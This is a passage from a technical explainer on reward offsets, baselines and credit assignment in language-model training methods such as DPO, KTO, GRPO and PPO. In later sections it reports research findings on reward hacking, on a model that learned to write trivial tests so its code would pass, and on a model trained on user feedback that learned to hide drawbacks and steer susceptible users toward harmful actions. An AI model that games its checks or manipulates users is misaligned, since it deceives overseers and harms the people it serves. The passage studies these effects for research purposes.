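*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) fixes the level by requiring the scores of all compared items to sum to zero. One constraint is enough if the comparisons link all the items. But annotators usually compare responses to the same prompt, so the responses to each prompt form a separate set that needs its own constraint.

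### Scores from different prompts

If a reward model gives 5.4 to a response to one prompt and 1.2 to a response to another, the first response may still be worse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that a single score is therefore not the probability that a response is correct, and that uses such as routing queries or blocking unsafe answers need an extra calibration step. If the offsets vary widely, the same score corresponds to different quality on different prompts, so the calibration has to depend on the prompt as well as the score.

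Offsets also cause trouble when developers combine several reward models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, did this with groups of five, so that one model's mistakes would matter less. They point out that the lowest or middle score is meaningless if each model has its own offset. Suppose one model scores two responses 1.2 and 0.4 while another scores them 5.0 and 5.6. The lower score comes from the first model both times, so the second model's opposite opinion never counts. (Averaging is safe, because the average of the offsets is itself a prompt-only term.)

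Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls 1.2 and 0.4 towards 0.4 and −0.4. All the models then follow the same convention of centering each pair's scores on zero. The scores still aren't comparable across prompts, because a pair of excellent responses and a pair of terrible ones have the same center. Reward models trained on ratings of single responses, for factuality or toxicity, don't have this problem.

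*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) compares ten reward models trained on the same data. Their scores for the same response had an average variance above 4, or a standard deviation of about 2. This spread is large because a gap of 2 between two responses corresponds to an 88% preference for the higher-scoring one. The paper rules out constant offsets as the only cause.

Annotators could in principle pin down the offsets by comparing responses to different prompts, because the reward gap then includes c(x₁) − c(x₂), which doesn't cancel. If these comparisons linked all the prompts, they would determine every offset up to a single constant. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory allows such comparisons and argues that they improve annotation quality, because the gaps tend to be larger. It is less clear what the offsets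 would mean, since someone choosing between a good recipe and a correct proof may be judging the prompts more than the responses.

### Deriving DPO

DPO starts from the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, π_opt = π_ref · exp(r/β) / Z(x). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β·log( π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β·log Z(x).

The normalizer Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which makes it very expensive even to estimate. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for the preferred response y_w and the rejected response y_l. Subtracting one reward from the other removes it:

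r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β·log( π_opt(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β·log( π_opt(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ).

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on this gap. Rafailov and colleagues substitute the right-hand side into it, replace the unknown π_opt with the policy π that they are training, and minimize −log P as before. This turns the reward model's loss into a loss for the policy, with the score replaced by β·log(π/π_ref), which they call the implicit reward. If the implicit rewards of a pair are 1.2 and 0.4, the loss is again 0.371.

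Adding c(x) to the reward raises β·log Z(x) by c(x) and doesn't change the implicit reward. In the earlier KL example, log Z(x) is 0.79 and the implicit rewards are 0.21 and −0.79. Adding 5 to both original rewards changes only log Z(x).

### One reward from each class

Rafailov and colleagues group equivalent rewards into classes and prove that each class has exactly one member of the form β·log(π/π_ref), provided that the reference policy gives every response a positive probability. Subtracting its β·log Z(x) from any member gives a reward of this form. If two members had this form, with policies π and π′, and differed by f(x), then π′ = π·exp(f/β). Both policies sum to one over all responses, so exp(f/β) must be 1 and f must be zero.

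DPO therefore loses no information that comparisons could have provided, and the requirement that probabilities sum to one fixes the reward's level for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues also interpret β·log Z(x) as a baseline. DPO doesn't need a separate baseline, but PPO has to learn one or approximate it, for instance by subtracting the score of one human-written response to the same prompt.

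The theorem concerns rewards for all possible responses, but a real dataset compares only a few per prompt. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that multiplying the probabilities of both compared responses by the same factor leaves the DPO loss unchanged. Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred response 0.4, the rejected one 0.4 and everything else 0.2. A policy with 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 then has the same loss as one with 0.3, 0.15 and 0.55, although the second makes the preferred response less likely than under the reference policy. The scaling shifts the implicit rewards of the two compared responses by the same amount but doesn't shift all the others by that amount, so it isn't a prompt-only term, and it changes the policy.

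*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work on control tasks that attributed excessive weight on actions outside the data to a similar invariance. That work gave the rejected action a smaller weight in the loss so that a shift shared by both actions would no longer cancel.

There is also a dispute about when DPO and reinforcement learning on a learned reward pursue the same goal. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that they do only if, for every pair,

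log( π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) > −( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) / β.

The condition contains the reward gap, in which c(x) cancels, and it doesn't contain Z(x). A prompt-only term can't make it true or false.

### Prompt-level choices that do matter

The term cancels only if the same amount is added to both responses' scores. Other numbers that depend only on the prompt can enter the loss without canceling, and c(x) can still affect which training data developers choose. The table applies several rules to the two pairs of scores.

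| Rule | Scores 1.2 and 0.4 | Scores 6.2 and 5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 0.371 | 0.371 |
| Loss with all rewards tripled | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| Loss with a margin of 1 | 0.798 | 0.798 |
| Keep the pair if the gap exceeds 0.5 | kept | kept |
| Keep the pair if the better score exceeds 3 | dropped | kept |
| Label a response good if its score exceeds 3 | both bad | both good |

A prompt-dependent scale multiplies the reward gap between two responses. In DPO, a designer can get this effect by varying β across prompts. If people's choices imply a reward gap of 0.8, the fitted policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by exp(0.8/β), which is about 5 at β = 0.5 and about 3,000 at β = 0.1. Z(x) still cancels because both responses share the same β, but β determines how far the policy moves on each prompt. KAPPO can use a prompt-dependent KL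 weight for this purpose.

A margin is a number that developers subtract from the gap before computing the loss, so that the model has to separate the responses further. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists it among the remedies for weaknesses in Bradley–Terry reward models. A margin of 1 lowers P from 0.69 to 0.45 and increases the gradient from 0.31 to 0.55. With enough data, the fitted gap grows by the size of the margin. A difficulty bonus acts as a margin if a bug adds it only to the rejected response, and as a negative margin if the bug adds it only to the preferred one.

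Selecting pairs by absolute score is the easiest way to reintroduce c(x). Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings of film reviews, scored them with a sentiment classifier and formed all six pairs from each set of four. Adding a constant to every score for one opening would not have changed any of those pairs. If a developer instead keeps only pairs whose better response scores above 3, c(x) affects which prompts the policy trains on. Filtering by the difference between the two scores avoids this.

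### Losses on single responses

Users often leave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one response, and then there is no second response to cancel anything. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for such data. KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes relative to a reference point. For a desirable response, the loss falls as

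v = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·( log(π/π_ref) − z₀ )))

rises, where z₀ is the reference point. For an undesirable response, the bracket changes sign.

If an ordinary reward replaced the log ratio in this formula, the effect of c(x) would depend on whether z₀ also contained it. With β = 1, a reward of 1.2 and z₀ = 0.8 (the average of 1.2 and 0.4), v is 0.60. Adding 5 to both rewards raises their average to 5.8. If z₀ rises with the average, v is still 0.60. If z₀ stays at 0.8, v rises above 0.99 and the gradient, which is proportional to v(1 − v), shrinks to about a fiftieth of its earlier size. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that equivalent rewards can give different values of v, but their theorem assumes a fixed reference point. If the reference point were the prompt's own average reward, equivalent rewards would give the same v. DPO fits the same scheme, with the rejected response's reward as the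 reference point, and that reward always contains c(x).

KTO uses the log ratio, from which c(x) has already dropped out. Typical log ratios can still differ between prompts, and KTO corrects for this only roughly. In theory, z₀ is the KL between the policy and the reference policy on the given prompt. In practice, Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate one z₀ for a whole microbatch, the small set of examples that the hardware processes together. They pair each prompt with another prompt's response, average the log ratios and replace a negative average with zero. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (Richemond, Tang et al., 2024) describes this as assuming the same Z for every prompt in the batch. An error in z₀ changes how strongly a response counts, but KTO still pushes desirable responses up and undesirable ones down.

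The shared z₀ is a rough correction, but it seems to help. In a test on one model, setting it to zero lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 53.5% to 49.5%, while DPO reached 40.0%. Ethayarajh and colleagues didn't compare the shared z₀ with a separate one for each prompt.

c(x) can have a more serious effect through the labels. If the feedback consists of ratings, the simplest method Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest is to label those above a threshold desirable and those below it undesirable. That is reasonable for human ratings, because their absolute level is meaningful. With scores from a Bradley–Terry reward model, it gives the result in the last row of the table, where KTO lowers both responses to one prompt and raises both responses to the other, although the preferences are equally strong. In their experiments, they mostly started from comparisons and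 labeled the preferred response desirable and the rejected one undesirable, which keeps the offset out of the labels.

### Regressing on rewards

The formula for the reward in terms of the policy also suggests using plain regression to adjust π until β·log(π/π_ref) + β·log Z(x) matches the reward of each response. Z(x) is again the difficulty, and *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) removes it by sampling two responses per prompt and fitting the difference between their rewards. The ratios in its loss compare the new policy with the one from the previous round. Both c(x) and Z(x) cancel in every pair, as in P3O, even when one of the responses comes from a fixed dataset. A 6.9-billion-parameter model did better at summarizing forum posts when trained with REBEL than with PPO, DPO or RLOO.

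Richemond and colleagues wanted to use single responses, so they had to estimate the missing term. Their method, direct reward optimization (DRO), trains a value function V(x) along with the policy and minimizes the average of

½·( r(x, y) − V(x) − β·log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) )².

At the optimum, V(x) equals β·log Z(x). Adding a prompt-only term c(x) to the reward raises this optimum by c(x), so the term has no effect once V has learned it. V is similar to PPO's critic, but errors in V do more harm because DRO learns from a fixed dataset, and the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero only over responses from the current policy. Richemond and colleagues stress that V therefore does more than reduce variance, and that leaving it out biases the policy.

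The two-response KL example shows how large the bias can be. Suppose every response gets a bonus of 2, and V stays at 0.79, the correct value without the bonus. If the dataset is sampled from the reference policy, the policy that minimizes the loss gives the good response a probability of 0.77 instead of 0.86. If the dataset contains good and bad responses equally often, the probability is 0.67, below the 0.7 it had before training.

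Richemond and colleagues tested the value function by training T5 language models on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of rated responses. A prompt-specific V helped only when it had its own network. With separate networks for policy and value, the trained model beat its starting point in 76.6% of comparisons when V could differ between prompts and in 72.1% when each batch shared one value. With a single network for both, the figures were 55.5% and 57.6%. They also tried a version without V, which minimizes the variance of r − β·log(π/π_ref) across a batch of different prompts. Differences in c(x) add to that variance, and this version did worse than the one with V. *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (2025) reports that training policy and value together is often unstable, especially when the data come from a very different policy, and proposes a method without a learned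 value function.

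## How can a term with zero expected gradient still change the policy?

The term's expected gradient is zero for a single step on responses sampled from the current policy, when the reward enters the update unchanged. Real training takes many steps from small samples, reuses old responses, clips probability ratios and often transforms the reward first. With small samples, the term adds noise that can determine where a run ends. Old responses, clipping and transformations can make the term push the policy consistently in one direction. A trainer that subtracts the term exactly, as GRPO does, avoids these effects unless it transforms the reward before subtracting. Otherwise, the risk comes from any part of the term that the baseline doesn't remove, for example because a critic hasn't learned it yet.

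### Luck that reinforces itself

An uncancelled offset acts like a change in the baseline, which can affect which action the policy settles on as well as how fast it learns. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) tested two baselines on a problem with three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0. One baseline was 0.5 above the value that minimizes variance and the other was 0.5 below it, so both produced the same variance. All fifteen runs with the higher baseline reached the best action, but some with the lower one settled on the action worth 0.7.

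The difference comes from the sign of the advantage. A low baseline makes most advantages positive, so training reinforces whatever actions the policy sampled, and the policy then samples them again. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. A high baseline makes most advantages negative, which moves the policy away from the actions it just sampled, so it keeps trying others. An uncancelled bonus acts like a low baseline, and an uncancelled penalty like a high one.

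In another experiment, the better of two actions had a reward of 1, the worse had a reward of 0, and the baseline was fixed at −1. Subtracting this baseline adds an offset of 1 to both rewards, making them 2 and 1. At three increasing step sizes, 5%, 14% and 22% of runs ended on the worse action. The runs used the natural policy gradient, which here divides each step by the probability of the sampled action. For this method, the paper also gives a lower bound on the chance that the policy never samples the better action. If that action starts with probability 0.27 and the step size is 0.1, the bound is about 1% for an offset of 1 and 38% for an offset of 5.

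*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei et al., 2023) explains why such runs don't recover. Suppose the policy keeps sampling one mediocre action. With positive rewards and no baseline, the chance of sampling anything else falls exponentially, so fast that the policy may never sample another action. If the baseline is the policy's true expected reward, it approaches the mediocre action's own reward as that action takes over. The advantage then shrinks towards zero, and the chance of sampling something else falls only in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps. That is slow enough to guarantee that the policy eventually tries every action, and the paper proves that it converges to the best one.

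The effect of a prompt-only term c(x) depends on whether the baseline contains it. If it does, the term cancels and the advantage can shrink to zero. Otherwise, the advantage stays near c(x) however dominant the mediocre response becomes, and training continues to reinforce that response. Variance can't explain the difference, because it is unbounded with or without the baseline.

The guaranteed result can take a long time to appear. In a simulation with 20 actions and very noisy rewards, the policy started with a probability of 0.88 on the second-best action and took about 8 million steps to move away from it.

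These proofs are for the natural policy gradient on small problems, and language-model trainers rarely use that method. For the ordinary gradient, Chung and colleagues prove that the policy converges to the better of two actions, but they observed runs that stayed near the worse one. In a grid world with four rooms, they used the exact value of every action and varied only the baseline. When they lowered it by 1, the agent ended up with a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. Higher baselines tended to lead to more reward and kept the policy more varied.

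An offset that acts through small samples therefore adds noise, and which response a training run converges on is random. The offset has a more systematic effect on how quickly responses lose variety, since positive offsets speed up the loss and negative ones slow it down.

### Responses from an older policy

Generating responses is slow, so trainers often use each batch for several updates or let separate machines generate text with an older copy of the policy. Let μ(y|x) be the policy that wrote the responses. Without importance weights, the average score becomes

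Σ_y μ(y|x) · ∇π(y|x) / π(y|x) = −∇KL(μ‖π).

This is zero if μ equals π, but not in general. The equality with the KL gradient holds because KL(μ‖π) is the average of log(μ/π) over μ's responses, and only π depends on the parameters being trained.

A prompt-only term thus adds −c(x)·∇KL(μ‖π) to the expected update. A positive c(x) pulls the policy towards the older one, with the same gradient as supervised fine-tuning on the older policy's responses, both good and bad. A negative c(x) pushes the policy away from the older one. In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) prove this for baselines, which have the opposite sign. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) splits an update with a lowered baseline into plain REINFORCE and imitation of the older policy.

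In the one-logit example, suppose the policy gives the good response probability 0.7 but the data come from an older policy that gave it 0.5. The average score is 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.7 = −0.2. The table shows what happens when training continues on these data with a constant c added to the rewards of 1 and 0.

| c | Expected gradient at p = 0.7 | Where p ends up |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | +0.55 | 1 (but 0 if it starts below 1/3) |
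| 0 | +0.15 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.05 | 0.67 |
| 5 | −0.85 | 0.55 |

With c = 5, training makes the good response less likely, and averaging over more data won't fix this. A difficulty bonus that the baseline doesn't account for would therefore make the policy imitate its old attempts most strongly on hard prompts, where most of those attempts failed.

If the trainer keeps replacing the older policy with the new one, a positive offset only slows progress. With c = 5, training to convergence multiplies the odds of the good response by 6/5 before each replacement. In *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) prove that a policy stored as a table of probabilities improves on the older policy whenever the baseline is below the older policy's average reward. When the baseline is at or above that average, the new policy typically puts all its probability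 on a single response, which may not be the best one. In a simulation with 100 actions and an average reward of about 0.54, the number of actions still in use dropped abruptly to one when the baseline reached that average.

They saw a similar threshold when training language models on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. The rewards were 1 and −1, and the copy of the policy that wrote the responses was updated only every 250 steps. They used the group mean as the baseline, then shifted it by a constant. Without a shift, all seven runs of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed. Lowering the baseline by 0.1 made training more stable, while higher baselines made it collapse sooner.

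A leftover offset of +0.1 was therefore useful in this setup. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) gives the weights that such a shift produces. For prompt B, with one correct response in four, group centering gives +0.75 to the correct response and −0.25 to each wrong one, and lowering the baseline by 0.1 changes these to +0.85 and −0.15. To get this effect, a designer has to shift the baseline after centering, because subtracting the group mean would cancel 0.1 added to every reward.

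The results of Le Roux and colleagues seem to point the other way. They trained Llama 3 8B on GSM8K with rewards of 1 and −1 and treated the baseline as a way to rebalance the data. If a fraction p of responses is correct and the baseline is b, correct responses carry a share of the total weight equal to

p(1 − b) / (p(1 − b) + (1 − p)(1 + b)).

Accuracy was highest when this share was 10–20%, whether 10% or 50% of the responses were correct. Setting b to the average reward always makes the share 50%, so the best baselines were above the average. In Arnal and colleagues' experiments, however, runs with baselines above the average collapsed.

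Le Roux and colleagues weight each wrong response by its importance ratio, capped at 1, so the response stops affecting training once the policy is unlikely to produce it. Arnal and colleagues keep lowering its probability at full strength. Whether a leftover offset helps depends on how the trainer handles these old failures. In Le Roux and colleagues' method, if 10% of the dataset's responses are correct, adding a bonus of 0.8 to every response would raise the effective share of correct responses from 10% to 50%, well past the best range.

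Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) prove in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* that, for a broad class of updates, training leaves the best policy unchanged only if the trainer does one of two things. The first is to use importance weights for whole responses, but the variance of these weights typically grows exponentially with response length. The second is to include the KL penalty in the reward and use a baseline that equals β·log Z(x) once the policy is optimal. The average penalized reward of a prompt's responses is such a baseline. A prompt-only term adds c(x) to both each reward and that average, so it cancels.

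Subtracting another constant from this baseline again pushes the policy to imitate the older one. Cao and colleagues interpret this as useful caution, because it discourages the policy from relying on responses that the data barely cover. Their guarantee uses a shift that shrinks as the dataset grows, but a difficulty bonus or a reward model's offset need not shrink this way.

### Clipped probability ratios

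PPO and GRPO use importance ratios but clip them, commonly to within 0.2 of 1. With that limit, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by more than 20% since the responses were sampled, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its probability has fallen by more than 20%. An offset that changes the sign of an advantage therefore changes which limit applies.

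In the earlier example, the critic had learned only 60% of a bonus of 2, so the advantages were +1.3 and +0.3 instead of +0.5 and −0.5. If each response is a single token and earlier updates on the same batch have raised the correct response's probability from 0.5 to 0.65, its ratio is now 1.3 and the wrong response's is 0.7. With the right advantages, both responses have passed their clipping limits and the gradient is zero. With the partly learned bonus, the wrong response has a positive advantage, so its lower limit no longer applies. The expected gradient becomes 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.3 × (−0.65) = −0.07, which undoes some of the increase in the correct response's probability.

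A critic that overestimated by 0.8 would produce the same −0.07. Both advantages would then be negative, so the upper limit would no longer clip the correct response, and training would push its probability back down. When the offset determines the sign of every advantage, clipping removes part of a sum that would otherwise be zero, and the remainder always pushes the policy back towards the one that wrote the responses. This push is usually weak. It is absent from the first update on a batch, when all ratios are 1, and *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that GRPO training usually clips fewer than 1% of tokens.

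### Caps, sigmoids and thresholds

If a prompt-only term is added before the reward goes through a nonlinear transformation, it can change the reward differences between responses, and centering afterward can't restore them. Suppose the trainer caps the total reward at 5, and the task reward is 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones. With a prompt-only bonus of 4.5, correct responses get 5 instead of 5.5 and wrong ones get 4.5, so the gap halves. With a bonus of 5 or more, all responses get 5, so the rewards provide no signal about which responses are correct.

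In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested capping reward-model scores at 5. The cap reduced reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in the reward model to earn high scores without improving. But the reward model's score level for each prompt is arbitrary, so some prompts reach a cap on the raw score much earlier than others.

Their own method, Preference as Reward (PAR), avoids this problem. It replaces the score r with

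1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r_ref))),

where r_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. An offset in the reward model appears in both scores and cancels inside the exponential. A difficulty bonus added only to r does not. If two responses score 1.2 and 0.4 and the reference scores 0.8, PAR gives them 0.60 and 0.40. Adding 5 to both responses' scores but not to the reference changes these to 0.996 and 0.990, and the gap shrinks by a factor of 36. A designer who wants to keep the bonus harmless should add it after the sigmoid.

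GRPO would largely restore the size of such a gap by dividing by the group's standard deviation, but PPO and Dr. GRPO would not. Fu and colleagues found that sigmoid-like functions worked better with r − r_ref than with r alone. They attribute this to the steep slope near zero at the start of training. Differences in offset between prompts may also have contributed, since without centering they determine where on the curve each prompt starts.

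The same experiments include two linear transformations of the reward. One subtracted the running mean and divided by the standard deviation, while the other rescaled rewards using their running minimum and maximum. After an epoch of PPO, judges on a chat benchmark preferred the model trained with the first to its starting point in 0.03% of comparisons, and the model trained with the second in 67%. The transformations differ in both offset and scale, but scale is the more likely cause because it changes the strength of the reward relative to the KL penalty.

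Some methods train the policy to imitate its own responses, weighting each one by exp(r/β), where r is its reward. At β = 1, adding a bonus of 2 to every response to a prompt multiplies their weights by 7.4. This factor cancels if the trainer normalizes the weights within each prompt, but normalizing over the batch gives this prompt more influence relative to the others. The best distribution over its responses stays the same, but a network with limited capacity has to compromise between prompts, and the weights affect that compromise.

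The bonus can do more damage when training uses an acceptance threshold. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that RAFT, which trains only on positively rewarded responses, is competitive with GRPO and PPO. Suppose a trainer uses RAFT on the two-prompt batch and accepts every response scoring above 0.5. Without the bonus, it keeps A's three correct responses and B's one. With a bonus of 2 on prompt B, it also keeps B's three wrong responses, so three of the seven training examples are wrong.

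If the responses come from the current policy, imitating all of them has an expected gradient of zero. The bonus has removed B's learning signal, although it was meant to increase the effort on B. If the trainer makes several passes over the data, B's examples also pull the policy back towards its earlier answers, including the wrong ones.

Using the group mean as a baseline may not cancel the bonus when a method also compares rewards with a fixed number. *Don't Let Gains FADE* describes CoRPO, whose baseline is the group mean or a minimum acceptable reward, whichever is higher. The minimum is a safeguard designed for prompts like B. With a minimum of 0.5, B's correct response has an advantage of +0.5 and its wrong ones have −0.5. The bonus raises the group mean to 2.25, so the minimum no longer applies and the advantages become +0.75 and −0.25.

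### Rewards from a coin toss

A reward can ignore the response without being a prompt-only term. Suppose the trainer tosses a coin for each response and gives a reward of 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The expected reward is 0.5 for every response, so the expected gradient is zero before clipping, as with a prompt-only term. But in a group of 16, the rewards differ unless all the coins agree, which has a 1 in 32,768 chance. GRPO turns these differences into advantages with an average size of about 0.97. Each update is as large as with real rewards but points in a random direction.

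Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model could improve under such rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of faulty reward signals, reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem test set, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on problems from AIME 2025.

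This result isn't evidence that a difficulty bonus can teach a model to reason, because under GRPO a term that depends only on the prompt cancels exactly. It therefore causes no random movement and leaves nothing for clipping to distort. If it were the only reward, the policy would not change unless a separate penalty moved it.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping. With a limit of 0.2, a token whose probability is 0.5 can gain 0.1 before its gradient becomes zero, while one at 0.01 can gain only 0.002. A token with a probability above 0.83 cannot reach the upper limit, because its probability would have to exceed 1. Clipping therefore favours what the model already tends to write. For Qwen-Math, that includes reasoning in the style of code, which Shao and colleagues argue helps it solve these problems.

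Wu and colleagues (2025, a different group from the developers of P3O) suspect that the test problems were in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, while Llama-3.1-8B managed 3.8%. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. If they are right, training with random rewards helps the model recall answers it has already seen. In experiments by Oertell and colleagues (2025), random rewards didn't reliably improve reasoning and sometimes harmed it. Oertell and colleagues attribute the reported gains to algorithmic heuristics and flaws in evaluation.

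Chen and colleagues tested the clipping explanation by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with and without clipping, using the same hyperparameters as Shao and colleagues. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. They also calculated that the typical size of the ordinary update term is at least 17 times that of the clipping correction.

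The comparison with and without clipping is better evidence of whether clipping produces the gains than the ratio of 17. If the gains appear without clipping, something else must produce them. The ratio can't settle this because, under random rewards, the ordinary term averages to zero over many samples but the clipping correction need not, so even a small correction could accumulate into a steady drift.

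Clipping changed how varied the policy's output was. Chen and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is high when a policy spreads its probability over many outputs and low when it concentrates on a few. Entropy fell steadily during training with clipping and rose without it. They prove that whether entropy rises or falls without clipping depends on the starting policy. For a choice between two outputs, small random updates lower the expected entropy if the more likely output has a probability below about 0.82, and raise it if the probability is higher. Accuracy improved in some runs where entropy rose and in others where it fell, so neither a rise nor a fall in entropy explains the gains by itself.

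The effect also wasn't limited to Qwen-Math. A Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 went from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of unclipped training, before its gradients exploded around step 150. It also improved with clipping. Chen and colleagues count this against the contamination explanation, but they acknowledge that both this Llama's base model and its teacher show signs of MATH-500 contamination. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B didn't improve as much despite possible contamination, which suggests that contamination isn't sufficient for the effect, though it may still be necessary.

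They propose that stronger models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. They define the damage as the total advantage that a group's correct responses lose when random rewards replace accurate ones, and show that it averages n(G − n)/G when n of the G responses are correct. For 12 correct responses out of 16 that is 3, and for 8 out of 16 it is 4. But n(G − n)/G is also the total advantage that accurate rewards would have given those responses. On average, random rewards therefore remove the whole signal for strong and weak models alike, and a strong model loses less only because it had less to learn from the group. The calculation helps explain why accuracy fluctuates less in strong models, but not why accuracy would rise.

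*Checking the Checkers* considers the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. Until someone settles it, a gain on a benchmark older than the model is weak evidence that the reward taught the model anything. A run with coin-toss rewards on the same model and test would show how much of the gain appears when the reward carries no information about the answers.

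## When does the policy influence a term that looks fixed?

Every cancellation so far has relied on a fixed pool of prompts. If the policy instead helps to determine which prompts it receives, their distribution d_θ(x) depends on θ, and the gradient of the objective gains the term

Σ_x c(x)·∇d_θ(x).

In a conversation, the second prompt x₂ contains the user's reaction to the first reply y₁, and this sum equals the average of c(x₂)·∇log π(y₁|x₁). Training follows this gradient only if the trainer multiplies ∇log π(y₁|x₁) by a reward from the second turn. So the same reward term may or may not affect training, depending on how far back the trainer assigns credit.

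### The user's second message

The support chatbot from the first section loses one point of reward whenever it answers an angry message. A customer asks it for a refund that the rules don't allow. The model can refuse accurately, for a task reward of 1, or answer evasively, for 0.5. The customer's next message is angry 80% of the time after the accurate reply and 20% of the time after the evasive one. The model's reply to that message earns the same task reward on average in both cases, so the table leaves it out.

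| First reply | Task reward | Average mood term at turn 2 | Credit from its own turn only | Credit from both turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1 | −0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Evasive | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The mood term can't favour one second reply over another. If the trainer credits each reply only with its own turn's reward, the accurate first reply scores 0.5 higher than the evasive one, as it would without the term. If the second turn's reward also counts in full towards the first reply, the evasive one scores 0.1 higher. With a discount of γ per turn, the accurate reply's lead is 0.5 − 0.6γ, so the preference flips at a γ of about 0.83.

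The usual baselines don't prevent this. A good critic predicts one point less after an angry message, which cancels the term for the second reply. But that prediction also enters the first reply's advantage as γV(s₂), so the first reply is still penalized for the anger it caused. Group centering over whole conversations doesn't remove the term either, because conversations with the same opening message can differ in the user's later mood.

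*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of the result for one-turn credit. It defines an agent as having an incentive to control a variable if the agent could get more reward by setting that variable directly. An agent trained on each step's own reward has no incentive to control later states and rewards, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning creates an incentive to control all of them.

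One experiment tested the effect of the credit horizon. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote test cases for a programming problem and earned a reward if they were valid and correct. It then wrote a program and earned a reward for passing those tests. With ordinary credit, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. Its measured reward was higher than with one-step credit, but its programs did worse on held-out tests. The effect of easy tests on reward isn't purely additive, since they change which programs pass. Still, both training methods used the same rewards, so the difference in behaviour comes from the credit horizon.

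### Training on user feedback

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users. In one two-turn task, a user asks whether to try something harmful, such as gambling. The simulator determines whether the user goes ahead, based partly on the model's reply. Users who go ahead have a good experience, which can raise their later ratings.

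The trainer scored each conversation by the ratings from all its turns. It used every reply in the top sixteenth of conversations as a positive example for KTO and every reply in the bottom sixteenth as a negative one, so a first reply could get credit for the user's good mood later on. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks of the harmful action, and many more users took that action.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding harmful actions with a good experience is unrealistic. All their multi-turn runs also scored whole conversations, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the credit horizon from that of the ratings. They tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training was unstable and harmful behaviour didn't clearly increase.

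The model also learned to treat susceptible users differently. In a single-turn task modelled on therapy, it encouraged harmful habits among them even when they were only 2% of users, while it behaved well with the rest. In another experiment, susceptible and other users had identical opening messages, so the model could tell them apart only as the conversation went on. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others.

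Some designers want the model to influence the user's mood. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses each user message as feedback on the model's preceding turn. Adding this signal to the final outcome raised average scores on tool-use tasks by 5.9 percentage points for an 8-billion-parameter model and by 10.2 for a 14-billion-parameter model. So although the model's next reply cannot change the user message it responds to, that message is useful evidence about the model's previous reply.

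*MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains models for emotional support, using a judge to track φ, the distance between the user's state and one in which all their needs are met. The paper argues against rewarding a low φ after each reply, because φ mostly reflects earlier turns. It instead rewards the decrease in φ since the previous turn, φ_{t−1} − φ_t.

With one-turn credit, rewarding the level and rewarding the change give the same expected gradient, because φ_{t−1} is fixed when the model replies. Subtracting it only reduces noise. With undiscounted credit for all later turns, the two rewards train different behavior, because the changes telescope to φ_{t−1} − φ_T. The reply then gets credit only for the user's final state, while a reward for the level also counts the user's state after every later turn.

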